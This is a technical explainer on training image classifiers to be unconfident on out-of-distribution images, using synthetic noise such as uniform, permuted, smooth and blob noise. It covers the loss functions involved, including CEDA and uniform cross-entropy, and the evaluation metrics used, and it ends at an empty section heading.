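# Synthetic noise as training outliers for low-confidence image classifiers

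## What it means to teach a classifier low confidence

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes. It learns the classes from labelled examples and then assigns one of them to any image it is given. A network whose ten classes are animals and vehicles will label even a chest X-ray or television static with a class such as "frog" or "truck". Engineers want low *confidence* in such cases, meaning that even the largest class probability in the output is small, so that a later step can set the image aside.

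Engineers can train a classifier to have low confidence by adding images that show none of its classes to the training data and penalising the network for favouring any class on them. These extra images are called *training outliers*. The easiest to produce are synthetic: random pixels, or training photographs with their pixels shuffled, often blurred afterwards. A computer can generate any number of them, and nobody has to collect or check them. However, a network that has low confidence on synthetic noise may not have low confidence on a real image outside its classes, such as an X-ray.

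Researchers call an image *in-distribution* if it comes from the same source as the labelled training images, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it shows none of the classes. The X-ray is a natural OOD image, and the static is a synthetic one.

### Softmax, confidence and rejection

The last layer of a classifier produces a score for each class, and each score can be any number. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

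Suppose a ten-class network gives a photograph a score of 6 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for the other eight classes. The exponentials of these scores are 403.4, 20.1 and eight ones, which add up to 431.5. "Cat" gets a probability of 403.4/431.5, or 0.935, which is the network's confidence. A murkier image with scores of 2, 1 and eight zeros gets a confidence of 0.41. Confidence is lowest when all scores are equal, at 0.1 with ten classes and 0.01 with a hundred.

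An operator who sets a threshold of 0.7 accepts the first image and rejects the second, perhaps passing it to a person. Rejection has long been used in handwriting recognition. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, reported a 1% error rate on US postal digits with about 9% of them rejected. The right threshold depends on how serious mistakes are. Denker and Burges (1992), in *Image Segmentation and Recognition*, imagined a customer who pays $1 for each percent of the mail read correctly, charges $10 for each percent misread, and does neither for rejected mail. If confidence were the true probability of being correct, the break-even threshold would be 10/11, or about 0.91.

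Softmax confidence is often misleading on unfamiliar images because it depends only on the differences between class scores. If a photograph is classified as "cat" with confidence 0.935, subtracting 20 from every score leaves the confidence at 0.935. The evidence for "cat" can therefore be very weak, as long as the evidence for every other class is weaker. Denker and Burges encountered this problem when they cut images of ZIP codes into pieces. One piece looked like a poor "5" to a human, but softmax gave "5" nearly all the probability because it calculates the probability of each digit *assuming* that the piece is a digit. They added an eleventh class for junk. Training for low confidence instead keeps the original classes and tries to make their probabilities more even on unfamiliar images.

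### Why ordinary training leaves confidence to chance

Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the training images. Because these images are photographs and include no static, two networks can have the same loss but give completely different predictions on static.

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that confidence tends to be lower on OOD examples than on correctly classified ones, enough to make softmax confidence a usable detector. But the tendency is erratic. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) applied this detector to two standard network designs, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, neither of which had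 been trained to respond to noise in any particular way. When trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, both had test errors below 5%. At a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the detector also accepted 23.5% of uniform noise images (every pixel value drawn independently and evenly from 0 to 1) with DenseNet, but only 1.6% with Wide ResNet. When the same designs were trained on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, the figures were 88.3% and 98.2%.

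In *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, Vasconcelos (1995) trained small networks to separate clusters of points on a plane, then mapped their output over the whole plane. The networks confidently classified nearly every point, including those at the far edges, and rejected only points between the clusters. Training reduces errors, and the errors were between the classes, so it placed boundaries there and none around the classes. Roos (2020) similarly describes conventional training as dividing the entire input space among the training classes.

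### Scaling an input up

Most image classifiers combine linear steps with the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that, under a mild condition, for almost any input x, the probability such a network gives to some class on the scaled input αx tends to 1 as α grows.

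A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A straight line cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, so the ray from the origin through x eventually stays in one region. There, the score of class k at αx is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, with vₖ and aₖ fixed. As α grows, the lead of the class with the largest vₖ · x grows linearly, and its softmax confidence approaches 1. With ten classes, a lead of 1 over every other class gives a confidence of 0.23, and a lead of 10 gives 0.9996.

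The mild condition is that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which rules out permanent ties. Hein and colleagues could hardly imagine a normally trained network violating it. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant before the softmax, only postpones the effect. Training on noise doesn't eliminate it either, because the result is still a ReLU network.

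Other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, behave differently. Each score in such a network is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions centred on the training points. Hein and colleagues proved that far from all of those points, where these functions approach zero and the scores converge, the probabilities approach an even split.

It is tempting to take the ReLU theorem as the explanation for confident predictions on noise, but it doesn't apply directly. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely and remain an image. In the same paper, the median factor needed to bring uniform noise to 99.9% confidence on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 8.1, which turns a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 into 4.05. (Forcing the scaled pixels back into the valid range did not help much: 99.9% of the resulting images still got more than 95% confidence. At a factor of 8.1,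 though, most of their pixel values would sit at exactly 1, so they are no longer typical noise.)

Inside the valid range, confidence has to be measured. The most important measurement here is on smooth noise, which is made by blurring uniform noise or shuffled training images and rescaling the contrast. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.825 confidence on smooth noise, compared with 0.949 on the CIFAR-10 test photographs.

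### Three measures and two conventions

That average is the *mean maximal confidence* (MMC), the largest class probability for each image, averaged over a test set. The other two common measures describe how well confidence separates two sets of images. A made-up example with 20 in-distribution and 20 OOD images shows all three.

| Confidence | In-distribution images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
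| 0.98 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 12 |

The MMC is 0.905 on the in-distribution images and 0.452 on the OOD ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution image gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD image. In the example, this happens in 369 of the 400 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. A value of 1 is perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, OOD images tend to get higher confidence than in-distribution ones, and at 0 they always do. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a network that gave 0.99 to every photograph and 0.98 to every noise image would score 1 despite being far too confident on noise. This is a good reason to look at MMC as well.

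FPR95 is the false positive rate at a threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its value depends on which images count as positive, and papers differ on this. In the *Supplement to "Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions"*, Hein and colleagues label in-distribution images "True" and the others "False". Liang and colleagues also count in-distribution images as positive. With in-distribution images as positive, a threshold of 0.75 accepts 19 of the 20 in-distribution images in the example. It also accepts two of the 20 OOD images, so the FPR95 is 0.10.

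Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, count the OOD images as positive. The detector has to flag 19 of the 20 OOD images, so it must flag every image with confidence of 0.85 or below. Five of the 20 in-distribution images trigger false alarms, giving an FPR95 of 0.25. This is two and a half times the earlier figure for the same network and images, so FPR95 values from the two papers cannot be compared directly. The switch does not change AUROC, because Hendrycks and colleagues also reverse the sign of the score.

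On smooth noise, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 0.827 and an FPR95 of 0.818 under Hein and colleagues' convention, so a threshold that accepted 95% of the real test photographs would also have accepted about 82% of the noise.

### The image collections

The experiments mostly use a few public datasets, each serving as the in-distribution set in some tests and as the OOD set in others.

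- MNIST: small greyscale images of handwritten digits.
- SVHN: colour photographs of house numbers, 32 × 32 pixels, with the ten digits as classes.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as automobiles and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100: the same format and size with 100 other classes, some of them close relatives (it has pickup trucks).
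- LSUN: photographs of scenes, from which Hein and colleagues took the classrooms.
- ImageNet: a very large photograph collection that researchers use in many cuts, from the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet to about 22,000.

### From rubbish to noise

Training on meaningless images is older than any of these datasets. *Inversion of multilayer nets* (Linden and Kindermann, 1989) describes how to invert a network by adjusting the input step by step until the output matches a chosen target. Vasconcelos, who traces the idea of training on random patterns to Linden and Kindermann, applied inversion to digit readers and got shapeless blots that the networks accepted as digits. The remedy was to add random patterns to the training data and teach the network either to put them in a reject class or to keep all its outputs low. *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*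 (Bromley and Denker, 1993) used the same approach.

Vasconcelos also ran an early test of carry-over. He trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits, with and without random patterns, and then tested them on 7,800 handwritten letters, which they should have rejected. At one rejection threshold, adding random patterns raised the share of rejected letters from 17% to 28%, but at the strictest threshold the share fell from 64% to 60%. Results at the same threshold are not quite comparable, because the training also changed how many digits the networks classified correctly. Among settings where the networks classified about 80% of the digits correctly, random patterns gave a small gain, with 48% to 56% of the letters rejected, compared with 46% to 48% without them. Vasconcelos objected that the method works only to the extent that the random patterns happen to represent the inputs that turn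 up later.

The problem came back with deep networks. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* that these networks classify some unrecognisable images with high confidence. Liang and colleagues, whose detection method left the trained network unchanged, added 10,000 images of uniform noise and 10,000 of Gaussian noise to their natural out-of-distribution image sets. They tuned the detector's two settings on 1,000 images from each set and tested it on the rest. Hein and colleagues then included noise images in the training data of modern image classifiers, a method they called confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA). At about the same time, Hendrycks and colleagues did the equivalent with large collections of real photographs.

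## How the noise images are made

A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 1,024 pixels. To make noise, a program fills in the list without depicting anything. (Jigsaws of training images, averages of two photographs and photographs with added noise belong to a separate family, because parts of the original picture survive in them.)

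Noise recipes differ in how much they reproduce of what photographs have in common. The *histogram* of an image counts how often each pixel value occurs, regardless of position. The *correlation between neighbours* is close to 1 when adjacent pixels have nearly the same value, and 0 when one pixel gives no information about the next. The *frequency spectrum* splits the variation in an image into broad patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies). *Edges* are lines where the value changes abruptly, such as the outline of a truck against the sky.

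### Noise with independent values

Liang and colleagues make uniform noise by drawing the red, green and blue values of each pixel separately from between 0 and 1, so the images look like coloured television static. These values have a standard deviation of 1/√12, or 0.289. The standard deviation over the whole of CIFAR-100 is between 0.26 and 0.28, depending on the colour channel, so the noise has about the same overall spread as the photographs in that dataset.

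The average colour of uniform noise images varies much less than that of photographs. Averaged over 1,024 pixels, each colour channel of uniform noise comes to about 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.009. Every uniform noise image is therefore close to mid-grey on average, whereas photographs include night scenes and blue skies.

Liang and colleagues draw their Gaussian noise from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, then set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1 to keep them in the valid range. About 31% of the values end up at exactly 0 and another 31% at exactly 1. In nearly a quarter of the pixels, all three channels are at an extreme, which makes the pixel pure black, pure white or one of six fully saturated colours.

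Gaussian noise can look quite different depending on its standard deviation. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built a set of synthetic test images for classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each Gaussian image, they pick one of seven standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.5. At 0.05, the image is a grey rectangle with faint grain, and almost no values are clipped. At 0.5, about a third of the values are clipped. Hendrycks and colleagues also list Gaussian noise among their test images but do not give its standard deviation, so results on "Gaussian noise" from different papers may come from very different images.

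In two-valued noise, each value is chosen independently from two equally likely outcomes. These are 0 and 1 in *Bernoulli* noise and −1 and 1 in *Rademacher* noise, although Bitterwolf and colleagues use 0 and 1 and call the result Rademacher noise. With outcomes of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, the largest possible for values between 0 and 1.

Which version to use depends on how the network's input images are scaled. Hendrycks and colleagues keep SVHN pixels between 0 and 1, but they standardise CIFAR images by subtracting each channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If noise values of −1 and 1 enter a CIFAR-100 network after that step, they correspond to red values of about 0.24 and 0.77 on the original scale, which are fairly dark and fairly light but not true black or white.

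In uniform, Gaussian and two-valued noise, neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated and all frequencies are equally strong on average. Abrupt changes occur almost everywhere but do not form outlines.

Many ImageNet classifiers shrink images before processing them, usually by averaging neighbouring pixels, so the network receives weaker noise than was generated. For example, halving the width and height of uniform noise by averaging each block of four pixels reduces its standard deviation from 0.289 to 0.144.

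### Permuted pixels

Shuffling the pixels of a training image preserves its histogram but destroys their spatial arrangement. Neighbouring pixels become uncorrelated, the frequency spectrum flattens and outlines disappear. A photograph of a ship on a blue sea becomes mostly blue static, and an MNIST digit becomes a black square with scattered white and grey dots.

Permuting the pixels of a training image produces noise with the colours and brightness of a real photograph, which uniform noise lacks. A network therefore cannot tell the noise from the original image by its palette alone.

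This holds in full only if the shuffle moves whole pixels. Suppose an image contains a red pixel with values (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and a green one with values (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). Moving whole pixels can only swap the two. Shuffling each colour channel separately can also combine the high red value with the high green one, giving a yellow pixel (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) and a nearly black one (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Each channel keeps its own histogram, but the image now has colours that were not in the photograph. Separate shuffling also breaks up greys, whose three channel values are nearly equal.

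Hein and colleagues write only that they permute "pixels", which most naturally means whole pixels. Bitterwolf and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, say that in their own version they shuffle the pixels with "no remixing of colours". The 2018 recipe therefore probably moves whole pixels too, but this isn't certain.

### Smooth noise, step by step

Hein and colleagues use smooth noise for training, and they make it in three steps.

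1. They generate static. Half of the images are permuted training images, and the other half are uniform noise.
2. They blur each image with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation, here called s, lies between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels. Their aim is to give the noise more low-frequency structure.
3. They rescale the values so that the image again fills the range from 0 to 1, because blurring reduces contrast.

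A Gaussian filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve. At s = 1, the original pixel has a weight of 0.159, each direct neighbour 0.097 and each diagonal neighbour 0.059. At s = 2.5, the original pixel's weight is only 0.025, so the average depends on a much larger area.

The filter reduces contrast because averaging independent values multiplies their variance by the sum of the squared weights. For a two-dimensional Gaussian filter, that sum is about 1/(4πs²), so the standard deviation is multiplied by about 1/(2s√π). This is the same reduction as a plain average over 4πs² pixels, or about 13 pixels at s = 1 and 79 at s = 2.5.

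Blurring also makes neighbouring pixels similar, because their averages draw on mostly the same values. The weights for two pixels a distance d apart overlap, which gives the pixels a correlation of exp(−d²/(4s²)). For adjacent pixels (d = 1), this is exp(−1/(4s²)).

The table gives the results of both formulas for uniform noise, with each colour channel treated separately and the image borders ignored. The last two rows use the narrowest and widest blurs that Bitterwolf and colleagues apply to uniform noise in their much larger test images. One grey level is 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

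| Blur width s, in pixels | Standard deviation after blurring | The same in grey levels | Correlation of adjacent pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| no blur | 0.289 | 74 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.081 | 21 | 0.78 |
| 2.5 | 0.033 | 8 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 2 | 0.998 |
| 85 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.99997 |

Without rescaling, noise blurred at s = 2.5 would be a grey square with barely visible clouds. At s = 85, rounding to whole grey levels would erase almost all of the pattern.

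Blurring weakens fine patterns much more than broad ones. It multiplies the strength of a pattern that repeats every p pixels by exp(−2π²s²/p²). When p is 32, the full width of the image, the pattern keeps 98% of its strength at s = 1 and 89% at s = 2.5. When p is 8, it keeps 73% and 15%. When p is 4, it keeps 29% at s = 1 and almost none at s = 2.5. This leaves blotches a few pixels across, with no sharp edges.

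### What rescaling does to colour and brightness

Averaging turns the flat histogram of uniform noise into something close to a bell curve around 0.5. Suppose the darkest and brightest values lie three standard deviations from the mean. At s = 1 they are about 0.26 and 0.74, and rescaling roughly doubles the contrast. At s = 2.5 they are 0.40 and 0.60, and rescaling multiplies the contrast by five. In both cases the final standard deviation is one sixth of the range, or 0.17. (In practice a wide blur leaves fewer separate blotches in a small image, so the extremes lie closer to the mean and the final contrast is somewhat higher.)

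Rescaling also undoes part of what permuting contributed. For example, a dim, colourless photograph might have a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.10. After permuting and blurring at s = 2.5, its values lie roughly between 0.12 and 0.18. Stretching that interval to fill the range from 0 to 1 moves the mean to about 0.5, which makes the noise about as bright as noise made from uniform static.

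Colour is preserved better if a single stretch applies to all three channels, which is the natural meaning of "global rescaling" in Hein and colleagues' recipe. Suppose a picture of the sky has channel means of 0.3 for red, 0.5 for green and 0.8 for blue, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. After the same blur, the image's values range from about 0.27 in the red channel to about 0.83 in the blue. The stretch then moves the channel means to roughly 0.06, 0.41 and 0.94. The blue becomes more vivid, while the blotches within each channel stay faint, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

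On CIFAR images, the permuted half of the smooth noise mostly adds colour variety. MNIST has no colour, but its permuted digits are mostly black, so they still have more dark area than light after a narrow blur.

### Later recipes with the same name

Some later papers use "smooth noise" to mean something slightly different. In *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022) train on smooth noise that they describe as permuted, blurred and contrast-rescaled training images, and they don't mention a half made from uniform noise. Bitterwolf and colleagues make their smooth noise only from uniform noise and use blurred permutations as a separate test.

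Their blur widths for uniform noise run from 10 to 85 pixels, compared with 1.0 to 2.5 for Hein and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from the size of the images. The newer blurs cover 2% to 17% of the width of a 500-pixel-wide picture, a common width in ImageNet, while the original blurs cover 3% to 8% of a 32-pixel image. Relative to the picture, only the upper part of the newer range produces broader blotches than the original blurs did.

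Bitterwolf and colleagues also vary the last step:

- Their plain smooth noise applies one linear stretch to the whole image, so that the lowest value in any channel becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
- In "smooth noise+", each channel gets its own stretch from 0 to 1. This removes any overall tint and makes the colours more varied.
- In "smooth color", they pick a random colour and let each channel vary around it. The middle 95% of the values stay within a margin of between 0.1 and 0.3 on either side, which gives tinted clouds with low contrast.

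The blurred permutations use blur widths from 1 to 8 pixels, and the recipe does not rescale them, so they keep the photograph's average colour and brightness but lose contrast. If the photograph has a standard deviation of 0.2, a 1-pixel blur leaves about 14 grey levels of variation. An 8-pixel blur leaves about 2, which makes the image nearly a flat patch of the photograph's average colour.

### Blobs, flat colours and stripes

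Smooth noise has no edges, but Hendrycks and colleagues include *blobs*, which they describe as amorphous shapes with definite edges. To make blobs, Bitterwolf and colleagues set each colour value to 1 with a probability of 70% and to 0 otherwise, blur the image with a width between 1.5 and 4 pixels, and then set every value below 0.75 to 0.

The threshold creates edges by setting every blurred value to 0 unless it exceeds 0.75, so each remaining patch differs from its surroundings by at least 0.75. Before the blur, the values have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.46. A blur of 1.5 pixels reduces the standard deviation to 0.086 and leaves about 28% of values above the threshold. A blur of 4 pixels reduces it to 0.032 and leaves about 6%. The threshold applies to each channel separately, which produces red, green and blue shapes that sometimes overlap. At the widest blur, more than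 80% of the image is black.

The same collection contains images made up of uniform areas of colour. Some are entirely black, white, grey or a single random colour. Others have three coloured bands, or between 4 and 20 horizontal or vertical stripes, each in a random colour. A blurred permutation approaches a single-colour image as the blur widens. Single-colour images are the only ones in this section that a real camera can easily produce, when something covers the lens or the sensor fails.

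### How the noise compares with photographs

The correlation between adjacent pixels varies from one photograph to another, but designers of image compression commonly assume 0.95. It should be somewhat lower in small pictures such as CIFAR's, where each pixel covers a larger part of the scene. The table uses 0.95 for an illustrative photograph with a standard deviation of 0.2. The "typical step" is the root-mean-square difference between adjacent pixels, which equals the standard deviation times √(2(1 − correlation)).

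| Image | Histogram | Standard deviation | Correlation of adjacent pixels | Typical step | Spectrum and edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | varies | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.06 | mostly low frequencies; continuous outlines |
| Uniform noise | flat | 0.29 | 0 | 0.41 | all frequencies equal; no outlines |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1, clipped | 62% at exactly 0 or 1 | 0.43 | 0 | 0.61 | all frequencies equal; no outlines |
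| Two-valued noise (0 or 1) | half 0, half 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 | all frequencies equal; no outlines |
| Permuted pixels | same as the photograph | 0.2 | about 0 | 0.28 | all frequencies equal; no outlines |
| Smooth noise from uniform noise, s = 1 | roughly bell-shaped | about 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.11 | low frequencies; no sharp edges |
| Smooth noise from uniform noise, s = 2.5 | roughly bell-shaped | about 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.05 | lowest frequencies only; no sharp edges |
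| Blobs | mostly 0, the rest above 0.75 | 0.18 to 0.36 | high within and between shapes | 0 in the dark areas, at least 0.75 at an edge | mostly low frequencies; sharp closed outlines |

Smooth noise imitates the photograph well in how much adjacent pixels differ. They typically differ by 0.05 to 0.11 in smooth noise and by 0.06 in the photograph, while in unblurred noise the difference is at least four times the photograph's. The correlation of adjacent pixels in smooth noise also passes through 0.95 between s = 1 and s = 2.5.

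Smooth noise resembles photographs less over longer distances. The usual compression model multiplies the correlation by 0.95 for each pixel of distance, so two pixels 10 apart in a photograph have a correlation of about 0.60. In smooth noise at s = 2.5, the correlation at that distance is 0.02. Photographs combine large regions, such as a sky or a wall, with fine detail and sharp outlines, whereas smooth noise has blotches of roughly one size. Widening the blur makes the blotches larger but adds no detail.

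## How noise enters the training loss

A noise image has no correct label, so the ordinary cross-entropy loss cannot use it. Training on noise needs a second loss term that is small when the network spreads its probability evenly across the classes.

### The CEDA objective

CEDA, the method of Hein and colleagues, minimises the sum

average of −log p_y over the labelled images + λ × average of log(max pₖ) over the noise images.

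Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k out of K classes, y is the correct label, and max pₖ is the confidence. With ten classes, the logarithm of the confidence ranges from −2.30, when all classes are equally likely, to 0 at full confidence. A noise image with confidence 0.935 contributes −0.07, and one with 0.41 contributes −0.89, so lower confidence means a lower loss. The weight λ sets how much the noise images affect the total loss.

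The method assumes that the noise generator almost never produces an image that could have come from the labelled data. Otherwise, the two loss terms would train the network toward conflicting outputs for the same image. Uniform noise meets this condition because the chance that it produces a legible handwritten digit is practically zero.

### One training step

Networks train in small steps, each on a batch of images. A CEDA step goes as follows.

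1. The program draws B labelled images and applies the usual random crops and, for CIFAR, mirror flips.
2. It generates λB noise images, rounding up.
3. It runs both groups through the same network and adds up their losses.
4. It computes the gradient, meaning how the total changes with each weight of the network, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

Hein and colleagues set λ = 1, so half of each batch is noise. In this scheme, the number of noise images determines the weight of the noise in the loss. With B = 100 labelled images and λ = 0.5, a batch also contains 50 noise images, which together count half as much as the labelled ones.

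The number of outliers per step and their weight in the loss can also be set separately. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used 128 labelled images and 256 outliers per step, averaged the loss within each group and weighted the two averages equally. For image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues chose a weight of 0.5 on the outlier loss to keep the effect on accuracy negligible.

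At λ = 1 the network processes twice as many images per step. Kristiadi and colleagues compare this to doubling the batch size and call the overhead negligible. That is fair if the graphics processor has room for a larger batch; otherwise, training can take up to twice as long. (ACET requires far more computation because it alters each noise image in 40 gradient steps before using it.) The finished classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one.

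### Other ways to express "unsure"

The most common alternative to CEDA's penalty is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, −(1/K) Σ log pₖ, which averages the negative logarithms of all K class probabilities. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) writes it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The two differ only by the constant log K, so they train the network identically. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) calls the same formula the "Entropic Open-Set loss" and proves that it is lowest when all the class probabilities are equal.

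Kristiadi and colleagues point out that this loss amounts to putting each outlier into the training data once under each of the K labels. If the same patch of static is labeled as a cat, a dog, a truck and so on, the loss is lowest when the network divides its probability evenly among the labels.

When some classes are more common than others, the target could match the class frequencies instead of being an even split. If 90% of the labelled images showed cats, someone who knew nothing about a picture might reasonably give "cat" a probability of 0.9. Hendrycks and colleagues mention this option, but found that the uniform target worked well enough on their datasets.

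A third option is to add a "none" class, like the junk class of Denker and Burges. The network then has K + 1 outputs and is trained with ordinary cross-entropy, with every noise image labeled "none". An operator can reject an image if "none" is likely or if no known class is likely.

The extra class lets a network distinguish ambiguous images from outliers, which the other two methods cannot do. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that names the country of issue of one-euro coins. One side is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side should produce equal probabilities for all countries. If the training outliers are poker chips, uniform cross-entropy trains the network to produce equal probabilities for them too, so its output no longer separates coin from chip. A network with a "none" class can split its probability evenly among the countries for the coin and assign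 the chip to "none".

Dhamija and colleagues object that a "none" class requires the network to map all unknown images to one region of its feature space, even if they have little in common. Uniform cross-entropy only requires equal class scores, which many different internal states can produce. The objection is probably weaker for synthetic noise, because patches of noise resemble one another much more than unknown objects do.

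### What each loss does to the class scores

Write fₖ for the score of class k before the softmax. Since log pₖ = fₖ − log Σ exp(fⱼ), uniform cross-entropy equals log Σ exp(fⱼ) minus the average score. Its gradient on fₖ is

pₖ − 1/K.

Training lowers the score of every class whose probability is above 1/K and raises the others. Once the output is uniform, the gradient is zero.

CEDA's penalty equals f_m − log Σ exp(fⱼ), where m is the class with the highest score. Its gradient is 1 − p_m for that class's score and −pₖ for each other class's score. With a "none" class, a noise image produces a gradient of pₖ for each known class's score and p_none − 1 for the "none" score.

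Suppose a noise image gets the scores from the earlier cat example: 6 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for the other eight classes. If the "none" class also starts at 0, the gradients are as follows. Training lowers scores with positive gradients and raises those with negative ones.

| Loss on the noise image | "Cat" | "Dog" | Each of the other eight | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform cross-entropy | 0.835 | −0.053 | −0.098 | – |
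| Maximal log confidence (CEDA) | 0.065 | −0.047 | −0.002 | – |
| "None" class | 0.933 | 0.046 | 0.002 | −0.998 |

CEDA's penalty pushes "cat" down about one-thirteenth as strongly as uniform cross-entropy, and it mostly raises the runner-up class. The gap widens as confidence grows, and at a confidence of 0.9999, the gradient on the top class is 0.0001 for CEDA's penalty and 0.9 for uniform cross-entropy. The formula as written is therefore weakest on the noise images that most need correcting.

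This may matter little in CEDA itself, which includes noise from the start of training, before the network can become very confident about it. It could matter more for someone who fine-tunes a finished, overconfident classifier with added noise. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly fine-tuned finished classifiers, and they used uniform cross-entropy.

Near an even split, the difference is reversed. If one of ten classes is slightly ahead, its gradient is almost zero under uniform cross-entropy but still about 0.9 under CEDA's penalty. The penalty has a kink, like the bottom of a V, where the lead passes from one class to another. Each step lowers the highest score, another class takes the lead, and the scores jitter around the even split by an amount that depends on the learning rate (the size of the steps). Hein and colleagues reduced the learning rate a thousandfold during training on CIFAR-10,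 and the final network's mean confidence on noise was 0.100, with no visible trace of the jitter.

With a "none" class, the gradient never reaches zero, because the probability of "none" approaches 1 only as the gap between its score and the other classes' scores grows without limit. In practice, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, limits this growth.

### The ideal predictor

Suppose a learner had unlimited data and could choose the best output for each image separately. Under uniform cross-entropy, its output for an image x would depend on p_in(x), the density of the labelled source at x, and p_out(x), the density of the noise at x. Let p(k|x) be the true probability of class k for an in-distribution image x.

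At x, the labelled images push on the score of class k with strength p_in(x) · (pₖ − p(k|x)), and the noise pushes with strength λp_out(x) · (pₖ − 1/K). The loss is lowest where the two add up to zero. Solving for pₖ gives

pₖ = [p_in(x) · p(k|x) + λp_out(x)/K] / [p_in(x) + λp_out(x)].

The prediction that minimizes the expected training loss is a weighted average of the true class probabilities and an even split across the classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that the weight on the true probabilities is p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λp_out(x)), which is the probability that x came from the labelled source in a mixture with λ outliers for every labelled image. A classifier trained this way therefore contains a detector that separates labelled images from outliers, and its confidence combines the detector's output with the class probabilities.

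For ten classes, λ = 1 and an image whose class is certain, the ideal outputs are:

| p_in to p_out | Confidence, uniform cross-entropy | Confidence, CEDA's penalty | Correct class, with a "none" class | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99:1 | 0.991 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1:1 | 0.55 | anything from 0.1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1:99 | 0.109 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the class y at x is certain, CEDA's loss is lowest at a confidence of either 1 or 1/K, where K is the number of classes. As long as y ranks first, the combined loss at x is (λp_out(x) − p_in(x)) · log p_y. If p_in(x) is larger than λp_out(x), this is lowest at p_y = 1. If p_in(x) is smaller, it is lowest at p_y = 1/K, the smallest value p_y can take without another class overtaking it.

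Mixing an even split across classes into a classifier's predictions never changes which class ranks first, so in the ideal case training on outliers doesn't reduce accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' tests with uniform cross-entropy and real images as outliers, accuracy rose slightly, from 80.1% to 80.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.8% to 94.2% on SVHN, though they had worried it might fall.

Real networks also behave much as the shared theory suggests. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with a large photograph collection as outliers and averaged the FPR95 over seven test sets. An ordinary classifier scored 53.0%, uniform cross-entropy 15.2%, and a "none" class between 16.5% and 18.8%, depending on how they turned its outputs into a single score. A network with a separate output for the detector, its parts combined with the formula above, scored 16.1%. No method was consistently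 best across five pairings of labelled data and outliers. However, Hendrycks and colleagues found a reject class less competitive.

Those comparisons used photographs as outliers. Kristiadi and colleagues made one with smooth noise, using Bayesian networks, which average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights. With one standard approximation, the average false positive rates over six test sets were:

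| Labelled data | "None" class | Uniform cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10.5% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.4% | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5% | 56.4% |

Neither loss wins throughout, so the choice of loss is unlikely to explain why noise training works on some images and fails on others.

### What unlimited uniform noise would achieve

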